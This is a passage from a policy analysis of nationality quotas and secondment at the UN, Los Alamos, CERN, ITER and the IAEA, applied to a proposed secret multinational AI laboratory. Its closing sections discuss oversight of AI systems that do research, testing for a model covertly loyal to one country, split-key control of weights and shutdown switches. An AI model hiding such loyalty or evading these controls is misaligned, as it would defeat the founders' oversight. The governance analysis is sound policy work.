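Under a quota, people with the same passport count the same. Yakimetz was a Soviet official on loan until February 1983, when he broke with his government but remained a Soviet citizen. He would still have counted as one Soviet national after the break, though Moscow had lost most of its hold over him.

Quotas also don't cover where staff trained. Thirteen of the 14 economics departments in the study by Clark and colleagues are American, and the other is in Israel. An organization could recruit economists from 50 countries who had all trained in the same few places. If training shapes their advice, such a staff would be far less diverse than it looked. In a summary for Bocconi University, Kentikelenis, who co-wrote the study of mission chiefs, recommends hiring people with a wider range of views and making individual officials more accountable for their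 decisions. He warns that too much oversight could make staff slow and rigid in a crisis.

A rule aimed at career incentives would look different from a quota. It could limit the share of staff on loan in sensitive departments, or require officials to give up their right to return before they take certain posts. The organization could also ask the government for several candidates for each secondment and choose among them, which would weaken the government's control over selection. None of these rules would stop a government from rewarding someone informally years later, and a ban on return would deter many good candidates.

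### The case for secondment

Some skills are hard to keep up outside government service. A military planner who left the army ten years ago may know little about its current equipment, and few UN careers would give a bomb-disposal specialist enough practice. Governments have lent scientists to wartime and fusion projects for similar reasons. The UN would also have little reason to employ military planners or bomb-disposal specialists permanently if it needs them only for some missions.

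Lent staff can also start before the budget is ready. The Assembly recognized this in 1997 when it kept an exception for urgent help with new tasks. After the budget cuts of 2026, this exception may become more important, and the temptation to stretch it may grow. Before those cuts, the Secretariat had already told ACABQ that staff outside its normal workforce might become more important in some areas.

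Secondment can also bring in people whose governments would not otherwise let them join. The Soviet Union might have sent nobody if its citizens had been free to stay at the UN for life. The UN would then have had a more independent staff, but perhaps less Soviet cooperation.

The argument about trust is harder to test. A defence ministry may share plans or intelligence more readily with an officer it knows and expects back, and a government may be more willing to send troops if one of its own officers has helped plan the mission. Both claims are plausible, and they help explain why rich states wanted to end the free loans gradually. But the officer can also pass information back to the ministry, and the UN would find that very hard to detect.

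## Joint laboratories and inspectorates: Los Alamos, CERN, ITER and the IAEA

Rare skills and secrecy limit how widely an organization can spread posts among nationalities, because only a few countries may have the skills, and a member with secrets will want a say over who learns them. The American atomic bomb project faced both problems when it took in British scientists on loan during the Second World War.

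### The British at Los Alamos

In 1941 British research helped persuade American officials that a uranium bomb was feasible. The United States soon had a far larger project than Britain's, and by early 1943 it had largely stopped sharing results. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill restored cooperation in the Quebec Agreement, which they signed in secret on 19 August 1943. Scientists in the two countries who worked on the same subject could now exchange everything they knew about it, but each exchange about large production plants needed its own arrangement. Neither country could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent.

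About two dozen members of the British Mission went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the atomic bomb. Four of them led research groups, including Rudolf Peierls, who worked on implosion, which used explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses that focused the blast inwards, and William Penney calculated the damage a bomb would do.

The Americans wanted the mission to consist of British subjects, but this did little to restrict who came. Otto Frisch, an Austrian refugee, became British within days so that he could go. Joseph Rotblat refused to give up his Polish nationality, and the Americans admitted him anyway.

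Restrictions by subject mattered more. The British could not work at Hanford, the site in Washington State where reactors made plutonium, and the Americans did not share the chemistry for separating it. At Los Alamos, British scientists worked in every division except plutonium chemistry and metallurgy.

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, and the American government decided how to use the bomb. Britain's only formal power over that decision was its right of consent. On 4 July 1945 its representative consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. Because Britain did not refuse, nobody knows whether a refusal would have stopped the Americans.

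Congress ended the exchange with the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which President Harry Truman signed on 1 August 1946. Most members of Congress did not know the Quebec Agreement existed. The act banned sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country, and some British scientists lost access to papers they had written. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent.

The scientists still had the knowledge they had gained before the law passed. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and put Penney in charge of the design. On 3 October 1952 it tested a plutonium implosion device, much like the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, off the coast of Australia. The wartime restrictions did delay the work, because Britain had to work out plutonium production largely without American help.

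Another member of the mission, Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become British, passed the implosion design to the Soviet Union. His case damaged later British efforts to revive cooperation. But Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, also spied for the Soviet Union, so a stricter nationality rule would not have kept the secret. Having foreign staff helped end the American monopoly on knowledge of the bomb but did not weaken American control of the laboratory.

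### CERN: who can apply and who gets in

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, publishes its research, so its nationality rules concern money more than secrecy. Under CERN's *Recruitment Policy*, staff come from the member states. Nationals of other countries can compete for a small number of physics posts. For any other post, they need the Director-General's permission, which is available only if no member state can supply the skill. Associate members pay less, and CERN limits the number of their nationals it appoints according to their share of the budget.

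Among full members there is no such limit. The staff rules put competence and integrity first and tell the Director-General to seek "as fair a distribution as possible" of nationalities. CERN measures fairness by a country's return:

return = share of staff ÷ share of budget contributions

A return of 1 means that a country's share of the staff matches what it pays. Evrard (2025), in *Careers and attractiveness / retention of talent at CERN*, a presentation for CERN's Staff Association, gave these figures:

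| Country | Return in 2020 | Return in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2.71 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 2.02 | 2.08 |
| Italy | 1.19 | 1.28 |
| Spain | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| United Kingdom | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Netherlands | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Germany | 0.33 | 0.30 |

CERN straddles the border between France and Switzerland, which explains much of their lead in staff numbers. Germany pays about 20 per cent of the budget and has about 6 per cent of the staff. Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Denmark together pay 46 per cent and have about 17 per cent of the staff.

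These countries have used their money to press for more posts. In April 2024 CERN's Director-General, Fabiola Gianotti, warned that several of them had openly said their support for CERN's future, including its proposed next collider, "might be contingent upon an improvement in their personnel returns" (Purvis 2024, *The shift to Conscious hiring at CERN*). In the governing Council, the rule of one vote per state stops any single member from abusing its position, as Chatham House argues. But some recommendations by the Finance Committee also need the support of members that pay at least 51 per cent of contributions, and the six countries could block those with the help of one more medium-sized contributor.

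CERN responded with a policy it calls Conscious Hiring. Recruiters must include candidates from poorly balanced states (those with low returns) among the finalists, and at most half of the candidates they invite may come from overrepresented states. CERN also set out to reduce "nationality clusters", which are departments or groups in which one nationality exceeds 25 per cent. In a presentation, it described this aim as "not a cap, not a quota". By the end of 2025 the clusters were fewer and smaller, according to CERN's *25 by ’25 initiative*.

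Poorly balanced states supplied 38 per cent of CERN's new staff in 2025, up from 21 per cent in 2024, according to its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). The difference is about 37 of the 218 people hired, or 1.4 per cent of the staff, so the returns will take years to change much. Member states also set up a working group on the subject, which made 15 recommendations, according to the *Report by the Chair of TREF, Sarah Verth, to the Finance Committee* (2026). TREF is the forum where member states, managers and staff discuss employment.

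The policy shifts posts towards large contributors, as the UN's desirable ranges would if the UN met them. Germany and the United Kingdom stand to gain the most, so the policy can hardly be called dilution.

Staff are also a small part of CERN's workforce. CERN reported that in 2025 it had the equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff, and 12,639 "users", scientists employed by other institutions who come to work on its experiments. At the end of 2024, American institutions had 2,101 users, more than those of any member state, although the United States is only an observer. Italy had 1,657 and Germany 1,260 (CERN 2025). A country can therefore have few staff and no vote and still get most of what it wants from the laboratory, which is access to the experiments and the data. Hoos and Irgens, who want a similar laboratory for AI, count the return of researchers to their home institutions among the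 reasons for CERN's success.

### What the break with Russia did to researchers

CERN suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In December 2023 its Council decided to let the cooperation agreement with Russia lapse on 30 November 2024. The decision applied to institutes rather than nationalities. It did "not affect the relationship with scientists of Russian nationality affiliated with other institutes", according to the resolution quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*.

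Before Russia invaded Ukraine, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN (Physics Today, *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases*, 2024). Just before CERN ended the collaboration, fewer than 350 still had a Russian affiliation, and most of them did not live in Geneva (blue News, *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus*, 2024). Those who did needed their link to CERN to keep their visas. About 90 found posts with institutions in Europe or the United States and could stay. CERN gave priority to people who were essential to its machines and to those who would have been in danger at home, some of whom had signed statements against the Russian government. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to data for a year to finish their theses.

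CERN made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, because the institute is formally an international organization. Scientists there can continue existing work but cannot start new joint projects. Russia supplies nearly 80 per cent of the institute's budget and 93 per cent of its employees, so critics such as the Ukrainian physicist Tetiana Hryn'ova consider the distinction meaningless.

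A rule based on affiliation targets a person's tie to a government employer, the kind of tie Vladimir Yakimetz broke in 1983. Such a rule let CERN cut off Russian institutions while keeping some of the people it needed. It worked less well for students, who had no reputation to help them find a new employer. Cutting off the institutions also left CERN and its partners to cover 50 million Swiss francs of promised Russian equipment and 2.3 million a year in running costs.

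### ITER: posts and contributions

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The EU provides five elevenths of the construction and the others one eleventh each, and about 90 per cent of the total arrives as components instead of money, as Loarte (2026) explained. The founding agreement requires the organization to appoint staff for their qualifications while taking account of an adequate distribution of posts in relation to contributions. This produces no fixed quota. The figures for the end of 2025 come from the ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026):

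| Member | Share of construction | Staff | Share of staff | Project associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 45.5% | 684 | 62.6% | 25 |
| Russia | 9.1% | 103 | 9.4% | 16 |
| China | 9.1% | 100 | 9.2% | 15 |
| South Korea | 9.1% | 73 | 6.7% | 6 |
| Japan | 9.1% | 58 | 5.3% | 5 |
| United States | 9.1% | 42 | 3.8% | 0 |
| India | 9.1% | 19 | 1.7% | 152 |

(Another 13 staff came from Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.)

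Staff in proportion to contributions would mean 99 people from each of the six smaller contributors. Only Russia and China reach that number, and India falls furthest short. But India also supplies many project associates, who work at ITER under agreements with institutes in their home countries. Counting both staff and associates, India has 171 people out of 1,311, or 13 per cent, which is more than its share of the construction. Most of the 171 are associates rather than ITER staff. Turnover among Indian staff is also high, at 31.6 per cent in 2025 compared with 5.5 per cent overall.

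The ITER Council, on which all the members sit, asked for a plan to diversify the staff by member and gender, according to the ITER Organization's *2023 Report on Human Resources*. Between late 2022 and late 2025, the share of staff from outside the EU rose from 30.8 to 36.2 per cent.

ITER's recruiters appear to have given nationality real weight. In 2025 ITER hired 18 of its 2,147 applicants from the EU (0.8 per cent) and 40 of its 1,239 applicants from the other members (3.2 per cent). This fourfold difference is hard to explain by the quality of applicants alone, though non-EU applicants may have been stronger on average, since moving to France from Korea takes more commitment than moving from Italy.

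Those figures predate the job cuts that the Council ordered in the summer of 2026 because of a forecast shortfall of about €170 million a year. The Director-General first estimated that 6 to 8 per cent of posts would go. This account comes from *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a letter from the staff union Renouveau & Démocratie, which opposes the cuts. The letter gives no breakdown by nationality.

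### Do national shares cost competence?

Critics of quotas argue that an organization that has to consider nationality will sometimes reject the best candidate. CERN's Staff Association agrees. It wants excellence to be the main criterion, with no quotas and no criticism of particular member states. It thinks better pay would attract more Germans and Scandinavians than any hiring rule would.

How much a nationality rule lowers the quality of hires depends on how many good candidates there are. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and does not vary by nationality, and recruiters can identify the best person. The best of 100 candidates will then be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 50 about 2.25. A rule that excluded half of the 100 would therefore lower the expected ability of the best candidate by a quarter of a standard deviation. With only four candidates,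 excluding two would lower it from 1.03 to 0.56 standard deviations above the average, a drop nearly twice as large.

CERN had more than 21,000 applicants for the 218 staff it hired in 2025, or nearly 100 for each place, and ITER had 58 for each new hire. Both exclude fewer than half of their applicants, so nationality rules should lower the quality of hires only slightly for most jobs. The effect could be much larger for specialists trained at only a handful of laboratories. CERN's recruitment policy lets the Director-General hire from outside the member states for rare skills.

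The critics' best evidence comes from ITER, although it concerns managers more than engineers. In the project's early years, the Director-General and deputies included a national of every member. The project fell far behind schedule, and in 2013 a management review led by the American William Madia called for fewer senior managers, a quicker change of Director-General, and closer alignment between the central organization and the members' own agencies, which place the contracts. By 2024 there were only two deputies, according to the staffing tables in ITER Organization (2025).

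These recommendations suggest that the problem was divided authority. Unlike a rule about who fills existing posts, a rule that gives every member a top post creates posts the work does not need. ITER also divides manufacturing by nationality. Six of its members made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets because each wanted its industry to learn how to make it. Dividing the work this way is expensive, and hiring staff by merit alone would not remove that expense.

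More recent experience does not support the critics, though the evidence is weak. In November 2025, after three years in which the non-EU share had risen, ITER's members noted that the project was ahead of schedule and within its costs, according to the union's chronology. However, they were measuring progress against a much later schedule adopted in 2024, and the organization had also changed its Director-General. CERN's main accelerator also beat its targets in 2025, but that year's recruits can have had little to do with it.

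The objection also assumes that hiring without such rules picks the best people. At CERN, such hiring left France with a staff return nine times Germany's, and French physicists and engineers are unlikely to be that much better than German ones. Location, language and pay seem likelier causes. If so, looking harder for candidates in Germany could improve both the balance and the quality of the staff. Roberts finds that the European Commission forecasts a country's economy better when it employs more of that country's nationals, which also suggests that balance and quality can improve together.

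### The IAEA: inspectors whom a state can refuse

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Article VII of its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, puts merit first in recruitment and geographical spread second, as the UN Charter does. It also requires due regard to members' contributions, which the Charter does not, and this gives large financial contributors a claim to posts.

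The inspected state influences the choice of its inspectors more than the staffing rule does. Under the standard agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency must send the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications. The state can object without giving a reason, then or at any later time, and the agency must propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors, but a single refusal carries no penalty.

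A state can exclude whole nationalities through its power to reject inspectors. Roger Richter, an American who had resigned as an IAEA inspector, told the US Senate in 1981 that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq's nuclear sites since 1976. In January 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions on it, Iran barred 38 inspectors who diplomats said came from Western countries. The IAEA said it still had enough inspectors for the work.

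Iran's refusals in September 2023 affected fewer people but did more harm. After Western governments criticized it at the agency's Board, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, whom diplomats identified as French and German. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, said that Iran had removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it, including experts in uranium enrichment. He acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted this but called it disproportionate.

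A state can remove much of an inspection team's expertise by refusing inspectors from only a few countries. Suppose that 100 inspectors can work in a country and 20 of them understand enrichment. The state rejects all nationals of five countries, which supply 30 of the inspectors and 12 of the enrichment experts. The team loses 30 per cent of its inspectors but 60 per cent of its enrichment experts. The agency's staff as a whole may still be balanced by nationality, even though the team that does the sensitive work is not balanced and has few enrichment experts left.

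Refusing inspectors by nationality limits dominant states, since it keeps their nationals out of places they would like to see. States have had some reason to want this. In the 1990s the UN commission that searched for Iraq's banned weapons relied on experts lent by governments, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The commission's successor employed its inspectors as UN staff, which addressed their ties to their governments without letting Iraq choose their nationalities.

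Secrecy can also increase the dominant states' share of the work. Bomb designs could help a country without nuclear weapons build them, so the IAEA shows them only to the few staff from states that already have such weapons. When Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003 and 2004, an American and a Frenchman from the agency examined its bomb drawings. Recruiting inspectors from more countries would not have given anyone else access to them.

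### Which comes closest to a secret multinational workforce

Los Alamos is the closest parallel of the four, because foreigners did secret research there alongside Americans, on a weapon that every government involved wanted. But the laboratory was American, and the British who worked there were wartime allies who were few and had no part in running it. Congress could end the arrangement by passing a law, which it could not do to an organization that several states owned jointly.

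Unlike Los Alamos, the IAEA is jointly owned. Its staff come from rival states, serve the agency alone and must keep what they learn confidential. But they visit other people's facilities rather than create the secrets, so an inspector who leaks can embarrass a company or a government, while Fuchs could hand over a working design.

ITER resembles a secret joint laboratory in how it divides costs and posts, and its members include China, Russia and the United States. But the members share the results, and each joined partly to take the knowledge home. CERN is the least similar, because its researchers publish their work and then leave. Its break with Russia is still relevant to a secret laboratory, because people had to leave when relations between governments collapsed. CERN could let them take their knowledge because most of it was already published.

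## A secret international AI laboratory: what each rule would do

A laboratory in which several countries did secret AI research together would combine the secrecy of Los Alamos with the shared ownership of ITER. Such a laboratory has so far only been proposed, but the UN has already applied a nationality cap to AI experts in a much more open setting.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to report each year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation, such as a university or a company, so no country can supply more than 5 per cent of the panel.

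The draft published in June limited only nationality (United Nations, 2025), and the one published in July limited only affiliation (United Nations, 2025). The final text limits both.

The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Their employers are spread much less evenly across countries. Judging by the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, 11 members work for American universities or companies, and nine of them are not American. The nine include an Iranian at Carnegie Mellon, a German at Meta and an Ethiopian who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya.

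Members with American employers make up 27.5 per cent of the panel, more than five times the share with American nationality. The limit on affiliation does not prevent this because it applies to each employer separately, allowing each a maximum of two members. Princeton and the Swiss university ETH Zurich have two each. Nobody has shown that members with American employers lean towards American views, but a nationality cap would not correct for it if they did.

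The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Ukraine abstained because the Russian member had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Russia had only one member, so the cap could not address this objection.

The United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, and the United States called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. This was a clear defeat for a dominant state, but it resulted from the Assembly's rule of one vote per country. It did the United States little harm because the panel cannot make or enforce rules, as the United Nations' *FAQ* explains.

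The panel is an easier case than a secret laboratory in almost every way. It reviews existing research on non-military AI, so its members need no security clearance. They keep their other jobs, must disclose their interests, and their names are public. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places, so the cap probably excluded few people the UN could not replace. A laboratory would need many full-time specialists and have to trust them with something governments badly want.

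### What the proposals include and leave out

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on the most advanced AI. It would choose researchers based on expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, "as possible", international representation, with no quota. *Taking control* (2023) also describes MAGIC as recruiting from around the world, with security clearances and closed facilities.

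Hausenloy and colleagues accept that open recruitment may conflict with security, so they propose letting many countries join the ban on outside development but only a few take part in the most advanced research. A country could therefore belong to MAGIC and have nobody working on its most important research.

The research organization Forethought has a more detailed plan for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, an international organization that ran communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent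 of the equity and the other eight 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve another 10 per cent for countries that followed the rules and sell the remaining 23 per cent to new members.

Forethought proposes no rule on the nationality of staff. The project would contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which would presumably hire the researchers. Forethought does suggest that other countries could bargain by threatening to ban their citizens from working on AI projects in the United States, and it lists access to foreign talent among the US government's reasons to join.

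*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle-sized economies build advanced AI without the United States or China, using national ties to "call home" leading researchers. As evidence that this could work, it reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than those two. The figure overstates how many are available, because it includes people who left their home countries long ago and may not want to return.

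*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European laboratory. Its member countries, at first mainly European ones and Canada, would have final control. The laboratory would bring together researchers from around the world, and its legal form would avoid the hiring restrictions that the paper says have "plagued" other European institutions. To protect sensitive technology, members would have different levels of access.

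### Votes matter more than hiring

These proposals cover votes and access far more extensively than hiring. That seems the right priority if the aim is dilution, because researchers can usually only object to what the laboratory does, while a vote can stop it.

In Forethought's plan, the United States could decide ordinary questions alone with its 52 per cent. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Companies can buy equity but get no votes. If they bought all the equity on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, which is enough to meet the two-thirds vote requirement without any other country.

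The real limit on the United States would therefore be the need for six of the nine founders to agree. Forethought's summary of the plan includes this condition, but the voting clause of its draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. Without the founders' condition, the United States might be able to make even major decisions alone.

Forethought's list of major decisions also leaves out hiring, so the United States could presumably set or change any staffing rule by itself, unless the founders wrote it into the treaty.

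### Sharing out 1,000 posts

Suppose the founders employed 1,000 people directly and shared out the posts by the UN Secretariat's formula for desirable ranges. The United States would hold 52 of the founders' 67 equity points, or 77.6 per cent, and has about 45 per cent of their population. Its midpoint would be the sum of three parts:

- membership: 0.40 × 1,000 ÷ 9 = 44.4 posts
- contributions: 0.55 × 1,000 × 52 ÷ 67 = 426.9 posts
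- population: 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.45 = 22.5 posts

That comes to about 494 posts, with a range of 420 to 568 if the founders also kept the UN's 15 per cent margin. The result depends heavily on the weight given to contributions:

| Way of dividing the posts | United States | Average for each other founder |
|---|---|---|
| By equity alone | 776 | 28 |
| UN formula | 494 | 63 |
| Equal split | 111 | 111 |

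The UN formula would give the United States almost half the staff, close to its 52 per cent of the equity, so it would do little to counterbalance the votes. An equal split would reduce the American share far more, but New Zealand would then have to supply as many people as the United States from a population more than 60 times smaller. New Zealand might fill its quota with administrators while Americans did most of the research.

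### What a cap would cost

A nationality cap would give the founders a simpler way to limit the largest groups. In an invented example, 5,000 qualified people apply for 1,000 posts, and two nationalities supply 70 per cent of them. Without a cap, everyone has a 20 per cent chance of a job. If neither nationality may fill more than 25 per cent of the posts, their chances become:

- the two capped nationalities: 500 posts ÷ 3,500 applicants = 14 per cent
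- everyone else: 500 posts ÷ 1,500 applicants = 33 per cent

The cap moves 200 posts from the two large groups to people from elsewhere. An applicant from either group becomes less than half as likely to get a job as an equally good applicant from elsewhere, which is seriously unfair.

The loss of quality is smaller. If ability follows the same bell curve in every country and recruiters can rank everyone correctly, the average ability of the people hired falls by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, because the laboratory still hires the best people from the two large groups and loses only those near the cut-off.

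A nationality cap can leave posts empty when the skills needed are rare. Suppose a team of eight needs a skill that only ten available people have, and nine of the ten come from the same two countries. If the 25 per cent cap applied to the team, the team could hire two people from each of those countries and the one other specialist, leaving three posts empty.

### Where AI researchers come from

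The best recent figures come from NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. *China is winning the AI talent race*, an article in *The Economist*, reports that 51 per cent of the researchers at the 2025 conference had started out in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019. The share who had started out in the United States fell from about 20 to 12 per cent.

If the laboratory's applicants resembled these researchers, and where they started out matched their nationality, a 25 per cent cap would limit the number of Chinese researchers but not Americans, even if the founders had adopted it to limit American influence. In the example above, 2,550 Chinese applicants would compete for 250 posts, and about 10 per cent would succeed. The other 2,450 applicants would compete for 750 posts, and about 31 per cent would succeed. Americans would get roughly 184 posts, well below the cap.

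Many of those researchers work in the United States. About 35 per cent of the 2025 authors at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, according to the same article. China would not be a founder under Forethought's plan, although it could join later. A rule limiting jobs at the laboratory to members' nationals might therefore exclude a large part of the American research workforce, depending on how many of these researchers have become American citizens. The conference data do not include citizenship.

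Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. This is some evidence against using where someone grew up to predict where they will take their knowledge.

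Newer researchers may behave differently. The Economist found that among Chinese researchers at NeurIPS with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017. A laboratory elsewhere might attract some of those who no longer want to move to the United States.

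Sources differ on which country has the most AI researchers, largely because they count different populations. Stanford HAI ranks the United States first, but ThePrint reports that the count behind Stanford's national figures excludes China. ThePrint gives totals of 220,520 for the United States, 50,460 for India and 48,520 for Germany. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* puts China ahead of America, Britain and Europe combined. Founders who wanted quotas based on the supply of talent would first have to agree on a count.

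### Clearances and compartments

Nobody has tried nationality rules in a secret AI laboratory, so the rules suggested below and their drawbacks are inferences from how other organizations work.

The state that hosts the laboratory will probably want to decide who may see its secrets. A host that grants the clearances can choose which Germans or Japanese get in, so it has little reason to worry about how many there are. States have used their right to refuse nuclear inspectors in a similar way. Hausenloy and colleagues would avoid a dominant host by choosing a neutral site, and suggest Singapore. Forethought would put half the computing in the United States, partly to persuade it to join.

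A joint vetting office could grant the clearances instead. The host could object to a candidate, but it would have to give its evidence to an appeals panel from several member states, and governments would have no veto over their own nationals. The drawback is that the host might know a candidate was a spy but be unable to prove it without exposing an informant, and the panel would then let the spy in.

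MAGIC would divide its cleared scientists into compartments, so that each group knew only its own part of the work. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, recommends trying something similar to limit the damage any one leaker could do. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he also warns that too much separation could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

If a laboratory compartmentalizes information, balancing its staff by nationality can do almost nothing to balance who holds its most important knowledge. It could employ 111 people from each of the nine founders while only 40 people, 30 of them American, knew the full method for training its best model.

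The founders could apply a nationality rule inside each sensitive compartment. No country might fill more than half of the places, for example, and at least three founders would need someone there. This would bring more governments close to each secret. Suppose each government had an independent 2 per cent chance per year of getting the secret out through its own nationals:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

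Here n is the number of governments with someone in the compartment. The chance would be 2 per cent with one government, 6 per cent with three and 17 per cent with nine. The figures are invented, but a laboratory that wants both balance and secrecy will face some version of this trade-off.

### Staff whom outsiders cannot count

A person with American and Canadian passports could count as either nationality, and each government would prefer the choice that left more room for its other nationals. The International Court of Justice assigns dual nationals to the country where they exercise their civil and political rights. That test is manageable for 15 judges but would cause constant arguments over 1,000 researchers, many of whom have moved between countries.

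Counting dual nationals towards the cap of every country whose nationality they hold would be simpler. People could still change nationality to get round the rule, as Otto Frisch did within days to go to Los Alamos. To prevent this, the laboratory could use the nationalities an applicant had held for, say, the previous three years. Both rules would fall hardest on migrants, who make up much of the AI workforce.

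Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the laboratory follows its rules. Critics of the UN can count its staff's nationalities because the UN publishes them, but a similar list from the laboratory would help foreign spies target people who know how to build the most advanced AI.

As a compromise, the laboratory could publish yearly totals by nationality and let cleared auditors from several member states check the names, jobs and compartments. Even totals can reveal who works there. If New Zealand's total fell from three to two just as a well-known New Zealander returned to a university, outsiders could guess where that person had been. Combining the smallest countries into one figure would reduce this risk, but those countries could no longer show their public that any of their nationals worked there. The auditors would also need protection, since they would know more about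 the staff than almost anyone else.

### People who leave

Governments might offer to lend experts to the laboratory, as they have long done at the UN. These experts would return to work for governments that could order them to use whatever they had learned. The laboratory could refuse loaned experts in its sensitive compartments and employ and promote everyone there itself.

Hausenloy and colleagues would require staff to sign strict non-disclosure agreements, with prison as a possible penalty, and clauses barring them from similar AI work after they leave. Few good researchers would accept such a clause unless they were paid while it applied. If 100 of the 1,000 staff left each year and the laboratory paid each of them for two years to stay out of the field, it would be supporting 200 former employees at any time, a fifth as many as its working staff.

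Enforcement would often depend on the country where a former staff member lived, whose government might want the knowledge for itself. Strict rules on departure could also discourage governments from joining. ITER's members joined partly to take fusion technology home, and a laboratory that let no knowledge out would need to offer something else, such as use of the finished AI systems or a share of the profits.

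Rotation causes a related problem, because each new holder of a post learns its secrets and former holders still know them. With 1,000 posts, 5,000 people would have worked in the laboratory after ten years if terms lasted two years, compared with 1,000 if terms lasted ten. The laboratory could give researchers long terms and rotate only the posts that need little technical detail, such as the chair of the governing board. But any imbalance in the first round of hiring would then last for a decade.

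### When AI systems do the research

Staff quotas are based on the assumption that people do the work, which is becoming less true of AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that by 2025 AI was writing a substantial part of the code at some large technology companies. Scher and colleagues expect that AI systems could eventually take over AI research and then produce far more capable systems within months or a few years.

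In the earlier example, a cap moved 200 of 1,000 posts from two nationalities to others. If people did all the research, the cap would change who did 20 per cent of it. If AI systems did nine tenths of the research and people shared the rest equally, the cap would change who did only 2 per cent.

A few people could have much more influence than this suggests, because someone has to tell the AI systems what to work on and decide whether to accept the results. Twenty people with that authority might direct most of the laboratory's research, and their nationalities would then matter more than those of the other 980.

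The founders could therefore apply the nationality rule to permissions instead of jobs. People from at least two countries would have to approve any change to an AI system's goals, any large allocation of computing power and any increase in what the system may do without approval. Brundage similarly argues that it should be very clear who can change a model's behaviour. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone, but two of its recommendations would suit a joint one. A board with binding authority would limit what automated researchers may do, and oversight would increase as those researchers sped up the work.

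Under this rule, a second approval would add to the delay that already arises because AI systems can produce results faster than people can check them. A government could also slow the project deliberately by telling its nationals to withhold approval, although staff who obeyed would be breaking their duty to the laboratory.

If the laboratory used an American company's model to do its research, that company's training choices could influence the results, and no quota on staff nationality would prevent this. Forethought would treat the choice of principles that guide the AI's behaviour as a major decision, and would not allow the AI to be loyal to any single country or person. Other founders would also need some way to test for such loyalty, but AI companies cannot yet fully explain why their models behave as they do.

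### Control over weights, computing and shutdown

A trained model consists of a large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so controlling the weights gives more direct power than holding a staff post.

Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder a part. If this proves technically feasible, six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Any four founders could therefore block decryption, and the United States would count as one founder, whatever its equity. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Forethought includes both measures mainly to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has produced AGI.

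The following comparison is an inference from how the rules would work, and assumes that the founders put them into practice as written:

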